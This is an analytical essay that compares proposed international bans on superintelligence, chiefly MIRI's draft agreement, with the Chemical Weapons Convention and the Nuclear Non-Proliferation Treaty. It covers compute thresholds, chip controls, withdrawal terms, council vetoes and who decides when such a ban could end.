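| Schedule 1 | Training runs that need an exemption | Experts list a chemical because they know what it does; a large run is banned because nobody knows what it will produce |
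| Schedules 2 and 3 | Training runs that need approval | A factory reports its work, whereas a developer has to wait for permission |
| Amounts too small to declare | Training runs that need no approval | A small amount of poison does limited harm, but people can copy a small model without limit |
| Kilograms and tonnes | FLOP | A tonne stays equally poisonous, but the same FLOP produces a more capable model each year |

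The convention grades chemicals by type and amount. MIRI's bands mostly use the amount of training compute alone, because no one can reliably tell before training what type of model a run will produce. The US Treasury's investment rules are closer to the convention's approach, since their compute threshold is ten times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The purpose test works for chemicals because someone who makes sarin knows that it is sarin. A company that trains a large model to summarize patients' records may create a hacking tool without meaning to. Loss of control could also cause harm that nobody intended. Scher and colleagues find the same problem in another precedent, the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but not lasers that do so by accident. They wanted their own agreement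 to prevent anyone from making superintelligence by accident, so they restricted work that advances towards it, whatever the work's purpose.

Article II of the chemical convention lets a factory produce a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the chemical makes up no more than 3% of total output and inspectors can visit. An AI rule can't copy this exception. The ability to hack may be an unavoidable by-product of learning to program, but a regulator can't limit it to 3% of a model, because a model either can break into a network or can't, and further training may change that.

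The largest difference is that AI models are easy to copy. The convention's members finished destroying their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. Inspectors could watch the chemicals being destroyed and know that fewer remained in the world. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and an inspector who watches its owner erase that drive learns nothing about other copies. Chemical formulas are easy to copy too, but someone who steals one still has to buy the ingredients and build a plant, while someone who steals a model only needs chips to run it.

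The analogy with the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties is therefore more accurate for hardware than for AI models. Chips, like chemical plants, are physical, expensive and limited in what they can produce in a year. A trained model has little in common with a stockpile.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone.

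These other members also accept safeguards under Article III. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks all the uranium and plutonium in their civilian programs to check that none of it goes missing. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Safeguards are meant to reveal a theft early enough for other countries to respond, but they can't stop a government from taking the material.

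In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, the nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. India had complained from the beginning that the treaty was discriminatory.

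Other members have similar complaints, since the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than 50 years later. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to a headline carried with 每经网's Chinese news report *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026).

### What MIRI's draft borrows and what it changes

MIRI's draft treats countries more equally than the NPT does on its main point, because no country may build superintelligence, including the United States and China. But those two countries initially control the agreement. The September version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed the older treaties more closely. It modeled its agency's structure on the OPCW and gave permanent council seats to the five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, on the grounds that the NPT would probably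 have failed without them.

Countries would also start from unequal positions, because most of the leading models that would stay in use are American or Chinese. A country without such models couldn't train its own, although it could download older ones or pay for access. Other governments might resent this the way they resent the NPT's 1967 cutoff date.

The reward for joining is modelled on the NPT. Members may own large groups of AI chips and use them for permitted work under supervision, as NPT members may run reactors. Sales of chips between members have a presumption of approval, but selling chipmaking machines to another member requires the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule for machines is stricter because a chip lasts only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built up its own chip industry and then left would have a supply for much longer.

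The draft is much stricter than the NPT toward countries outside the agreement. A country that never joined the NPT is legally free to build reactors and even bombs, though suppliers may refuse to help. Under MIRI's draft, outsiders are not supposed to have unsupervised AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and members may not sell them any without permission from the CTB, which would normally refuse. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in a member country over the internet, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end that too.

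This puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage, but a treaty can't legally impose duties on a country that hasn't agreed to it. Members can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, since that is their own decision. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify sabotaging or bombing an outsider's data center. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it lets a country strike before one happens.

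Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it can't join an AI treaty in the usual way because few governments recognize it as a state. It isn't an NPT member, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

MIRI also borrows the chemical convention's challenge inspection, which lets one member demand a visit to a suspicious site in another. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. MIRI's November version instead requires its council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The September version required only a majority. The chemical convention is the better model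 here, since an accused country should not be able to prevent the search.

### Iran and the short road from permitted to forbidden

Iran has been an NPT member since 1970 and has long claimed a right to enrich uranium under Article IV. Its Bushehr power plant uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The gap is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs need. A plant that keeps all 7 has to remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, and then only about 148 more to reach 90%.

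Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about two-thirds of the centrifuge work needed to reach weapons grade, by the standard measure, and enriching it to 60%, the level Iran began producing in 2021, takes more than 95%. By June 2025 Iran had around 440 kilograms at 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The safeguards worked for detection, since IAEA inspectors measured the stock as it grew, but other countries could not agree with Iran on what to do about it.

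Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, and the Associated Press reports that the IAEA can no longer verify what happened to the near-weapons-grade uranium. An enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, has never been inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks.

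Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent for the military action their draft would allow. The draft expects an attack to end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, but the aftermath of those strikes suggests that a government that has just been bombed may not let anyone in to check. Members would also promise not to treat such attacks as provocative, but the target is unlikely to keep that promise. If the attackers destroyed the chips, they could count the wreckage in satellite images, but they couldn't tell whether someone had removed a copy of the model.

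Permitted AI work can similarly shorten the time a country needs to train a prohibited model. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s in monitored data centers, where it legally runs old models. If it expelled the inspectors and used all the chips for training at half their top speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. It would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, in about two months.

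The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to solve this problem by limiting centrifuges and uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The same method gives a limit for chips. To need a year for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a country could own at most

5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 16,000 H100s

where the first number in brackets is one chip's useful operations per second and the second is the number of seconds in a year. Some single data centers have more than six times as many. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would take more or less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

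MIRI's draft has milder measures for the same purpose. The council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile. The CTB may require slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so a country would have to rewire its data centers before it could start training. Rewiring could add weeks or months, and inspectors might notice it. But a new training method that worked over slow connections would remove this delay, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

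### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It described its small reactor at Yongbyon as peaceful, but spent reactor fuel contains plutonium. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their measurements did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA used intelligence from member countries to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

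Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may leave on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice, then suspended it one day before the three months were up. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only one day of notice remained. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues concede were not enough to stop the program.

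Iran may also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On November 13, 2026, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate within the country's leadership. Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once the leadership decided to, according to a Russian report, Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026).

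MIRI's draft keeps the NPT's grounds for leaving but changes nearly everything else.

| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | Twelve months |
| What the country must give up | Nothing under the treaty itself | Every group of chips above 16 H100s, and equipment for making advanced chips |
| What it must show | Its reasons for leaving | That it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI |
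| After it leaves | The treaty no longer binds it, though others may impose sanctions | Members deny it chips and may attack if credible evidence shows work on superintelligence |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no earlier treaty whose withdrawal terms go this far. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, but a country that leaves it doesn't have to hand over its rockets. Surrendering the chips matters more than the longer notice. In the example above, the country needed only two months for a very large run, so a year's warning would help little if it still had its chips at the end.

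The clause sets no schedule for the surrender, so a country could keep its chips until the twelfth month, although it would remain under inspection until then. A country could also do as North Korea did, suspending its withdrawal notice near the end of the notice period and leaving years later with almost no warning. The draft could prevent this by making suspended notices expire.

The specific duty to surrender chips also applies only to groups of more than 16 H100s. A country that left the agreement with 1,000 separate groups of 15 could then connect them, because the agreement's rule against doing so would no longer bind it. Together, these 15,000 chips could exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. If the council insisted, the broader duty to show that the country can't build dangerous AI might cover these smaller groups.

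The clause would also be hard to enforce. It calls for "Executive Council-approved control" of the chips, and the council begins with two members, the United States and China. If the United States left, it would have to destroy its chips or move them to a place that China accepted. An American government that had decided its supreme interests were in danger would be very unlikely to do either, and the other members could hardly force it to. The clause is more credible against a country with few chips and no allies, but such a country is also less likely to build superintelligence.

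Scher and colleagues describe stronger methods that don't rely on cooperation at the last moment, though the draft leaves them out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, much as Aguirre proposes within one country. Or members could put their main data centers in third countries, which could seize them. All of these would be harder to escape than a promise, but they would also let a rival shut down hospitals and businesses that depend on AI, perhaps during an unrelated war.

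### Which features transfer

Combining a broad ban with a list that officials can change would transfer well to AI. The purpose test covered the Novichoks for years before anyone listed them. A broad ban on superintelligence could likewise cover a new route to it while officials worked out which thresholds or methods to add. But the broad ban would be less useful for AI than for chemicals, because it is harder for a prosecutor to prove that a project would have led to superintelligence than to prove that a substance is toxic.

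Numerical limits also have good precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent disputes about the meaning of words. But countries can still disagree about measurements. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high. Inspectors on site can count computing operations more precisely than anyone could measure a distant explosion.

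The nuclear treaty's approach of rewarding members with supervised access would carry over to AI, but Iran's case shows the risk. Access gives countries a reason to join, but it also leaves them with the equipment they would need to break the rules. Safeguards on chips would have to detect a violation within days, and members would need to have agreed beforehand on how to respond.

The older treaties can also survive failures that an AI agreement might not. The NPT is widely considered a success even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they can't accept the same rate of failure. They think the older treaties show that governments can agree to measures of this kind, but not that the measures would work for AI.

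Governments may not agree to such measures for AI before a disaster. The nuclear and chemical treaties followed Hiroshima and the gas attacks of the First World War. The blinding laser ban of 1995 came before any army had used such weapons widely, but governments gave up little by agreeing to it, because they could keep every other kind of laser. People who share Castro's view that AI is a tool will also see little resemblance between AI and a weapon.

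## Who may change the limits, grant exemptions or end the ban

Governments that agreed on a ban would also have to agree on who could change it and what would end it. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, though a later Congress could repeal it. ControlAI, MIRI and Aguirre would let development resume once people knew how to do it safely.

### Conditions for ending a ban

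The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* and three other proposals set different conditions for ending a ban. The statement appeared on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and more than 71,000 people have signed it. Aguirre runs the institute, and Tegmark is its president.

| Proposal | What must exist before the ban ends | Who would decide |
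|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably; strong public buy-in | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft | An alignment field with years of success; agreement that its methods work for superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and proliferation; a globally monitored development project | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
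| ControlAI | A mature science of intelligence, and AI that is safe by design | Each country's legislature, under the national briefs |
| Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty | Compelling evidence that the treaty's agency can safely build and deploy superintelligence | The same agency |

People who signed the statement seem to disagree about what would satisfy it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it only requires adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Russell might be ready to lift the ban decades before Bengio, and Harari might never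 see a reason to lift it.

Someone would also have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. In the 2023 survey that MIRI cites, most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Few people would call that a consensus on safety, but the statement sets no threshold for one. It also doesn't specify whether researchers at AI companies count, who know the systems best and have the most to gain.

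Dean Ball objected more to the condition for ending the ban than to the ban itself. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He didn't see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had assumed that this condition was a concession to people like Ball. The article argues that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, so the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers could meet that condition more easily, but governments would have to agree on what level is acceptable.

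Public support is easier to measure. The institute's own poll of Americans found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he counted everyone who didn't choose the 5% option. The poll covers only one country and doesn't show what would change people's minds. Making public support a condition would give companies a reason to campaign for it. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI, "We need to sell the public on AGI".

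In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a way to put the statement into practice, but their list of conditions for ending the ban leaves out public support. The list is only a suggestion in the paper's overview and isn't part of the agreement's articles, so the Executive Council could end or keep the ban whether or not the conditions are met. World leaders could also add conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment.

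Under MIRI's limits, alignment researchers would have to build their record of success on older models and small new ones. A method that kept such models honest for ten years might fail on an AI clever enough to see through it. To address this, MIRI would require experts to agree on methods for superintelligence, but they would have little direct evidence to base that agreement on.

ControlAI's condition is easier to test, at least in part. The Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* covers people's present inability to predict AI's abilities precisely and what a mature science of intelligence would look like. One sign of such a science would be accurate prediction. Before a permitted training run, scientists could publish the scores they expected the model to get on a hundred tests, and an independent body could check them against the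 results. This would not require anyone to build anything dangerous. But accurate predictions about small models might not carry over to superintelligence, and people could know exactly what a system will be able to do and still be unable to control it.

Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the agency that enforces the cap would also do research on powerful AI. Its scientists would judge their own work, and a favorable judgment would let them build the AI they had spent years studying.

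### MIRI's 30-day rule

Under MIRI's proposal, the Director-General of the CTB can immediately change the training thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any Council member can veto it.

Suppose the CTB finds that developers have combined permitted methods in a way that makes training ten times as efficient. The Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, and cuts the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to two. The United States approves, but China vetoes the change because it thinks the CTB misread its tests, so the old limits return on day 31. Members had 120 days to gather the larger clusters when the agreement began, so they would probably not have finished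 gathering the smaller ones by then, and a government that expected a veto might not even have started.

Scher and colleagues want changes to be difficult. They argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. For example, an American president who wanted a larger model before an election could not raise the cap without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues also worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit. A veto over tightening protects each country from a CTB that its rival has captured, and without one, both countries might refuse to join.

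This veto can block a decision to loosen the ban, but the argument against it is that one country can also block every cut to the cap. A fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve, so that country would get a looser ban without anyone voting for one.

Each new Council member would add another veto. If every member has an independent 20% chance of objecting to a cut, a council of two approves it 64% of the time, a council of five 33% and a council of 15 only 4%.

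The draft doesn't forbid the Director-General to reissue a change every 30 days, although a Council member could probably veto the new order. The Council can also recall the Director-General. Because the Council acts by consensus, one country couldn't force a recall alone, but it could block a successor when the four-year term ended. The draft doesn't specify who would make urgent changes while the post was empty.

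The Council could solve much of this by treating cuts and increases differently. An urgent cut would last until both countries agreed to lift it, while an increase would still need both countries' approval. This rule would give one official great power over two large economies, so governments might prefer a compromise in which an urgent cut lapses after a year.

The ban on superintelligence is in the agreement's main text, so ending it takes an amendment. The Council has to send any proposed amendment to all member countries with its reasons, but only Council members need to agree. Other countries can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council doesn't have to adopt their suggestions. If a country such as Brazil joined, the United States and China could rewrite the agreement without its consent, and it would have to give up its large chip clusters if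 it left. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, one vote against an amendment can block it.

The United States and China might be able to end most of the ban in practice without an amendment. The CTB can change the training thresholds, so it could raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP if neither country objected. Article I would still forbid superintelligence, but the main practical barrier to building it would be gone.

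### Thresholds that rise on a schedule

A 2023 proposal would leave fewer of these decisions to governments. Inspectors would supervise training runs above a lower threshold and could pause them, while runs above a higher threshold would be illegal by default. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule, but a neutral international board of experts could vote to lower them through a fast formal procedure if someone discovered a more efficient way to train AI. A developer could exceed the higher threshold only with the consent of every country in the agreement and a safety case that convinced a supermajority of the board.

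The proposal doesn't say how fast the thresholds should rise. At 0.1% a day, they would rise by 44% a year. If the experts cut the thresholds enough to offset every improvement in algorithms, it would be between 12 and 13 years before a training run at the cap, initially 10^24 FLOP, could match what 10^26 FLOP achieves at the start. If they never agreed on a cut and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would be a little over three years.

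The daily increase is meant to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends, which could happen under MIRI's draft if the Council lifted the limits all at once. No single country could veto a cut to the limits. But the limits would keep rising while the experts argued, whether or not safety research had made progress. Governments would probably fight over who sat on the board.

### One project exempt from the ban

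Some supporters of a ban would exempt a single international project. In October 2023 Miotti and two co-authors proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, proposes a similar joint project called GUARD. One reader of the plan described GUARD as a variant of an AI Manhattan Project, with a ban on competitors and more concern for international stability. The reader suggested that GUARD could gain the industry's support by selling shares and subscriptions, but its managers might then have the same reasons to hurry as companies do now.

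Supporters of an exemption can argue that somebody has to do the research that would allow a ban to end, and that a project without competitors can take its time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects a joint project to be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by large technology companies or particular states. However, the project it describes is a partnership between the United States and its allies, which China would hardly consider neutral.

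One early critic of MAGIC argued that no cap could justify exempting MAGIC from it. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If the cap is high enough that exceeding it might be disastrous, MAGIC can't safely exceed it either, because an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The critic also thought the public would accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that let a supposedly more responsible group build what was forbidden to everyone else.

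This is a good argument about loss of control but a weaker one about other risks. A well-guarded laboratory with no rivals would be less likely to let thieves steal a model or to cut its tests short. But if nobody knew how to control the model, good security and full testing might not help.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, partly avoids the problem by separating two levels of danger. Only an international joint laboratory would be allowed to develop very high-risk AI, and nobody would be allowed to develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. The laboratory would still need to know before training which kind of AI it was about to build, which no one can reliably predict.

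MAGIC would operate throughout the ban, whereas under MIRI's plan a joint project would begin only near the end. Until then, researchers would not build dangerous systems, but they would also have no stronger models to test their safety methods on.

### Planning the end in advance

Some critics of MIRI's agreement say it has no exit plan. They prefer a "controlled takeoff", in which governments gain control of AI development and then let it continue slowly. Developers would build the most powerful AI they could confidently control and use it for safety research. One of these critics says MIRI's research bans would slow the alignment work that could end the halt. He accepts that the halt might need to last for decades, but not that it certainly will.

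A defender replies that the agreement creates a governing body, which can relax the rules once developers produce credible safety cases. The defender thinks there is little point in writing a detailed plan now, because officials will know more by then. Another defender adds that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask this body for it. The critic answers that once the body starts approving AI development, MIRI's plan becomes a controlled takeoff. The first defender sees little difference between the plans in the long run, because MIRI also wants people to build superintelligence eventually, after much more preparation and perhaps after making humans more intelligent.

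The Council could adopt an exit plan later, as the defenders say, but they assume the agreement will last until someone is ready to end it safely. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 26% chance of collapsing within ten years and 60% within 30. The critic says such regimes often broke down in war games.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. Those leaders might have to decide quickly, with none of MIRI's conditions met.

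Even without knowing how to align a superintelligence, governments could agree in advance how fast a cap may rise, what evidence the Council must publish before raising it, and which safety research should get more computing power first. These terms wouldn't stop a government determined to race, but they would let one that only feared a rival's secret project propose a slow, supervised increase instead of cancelling the ban.
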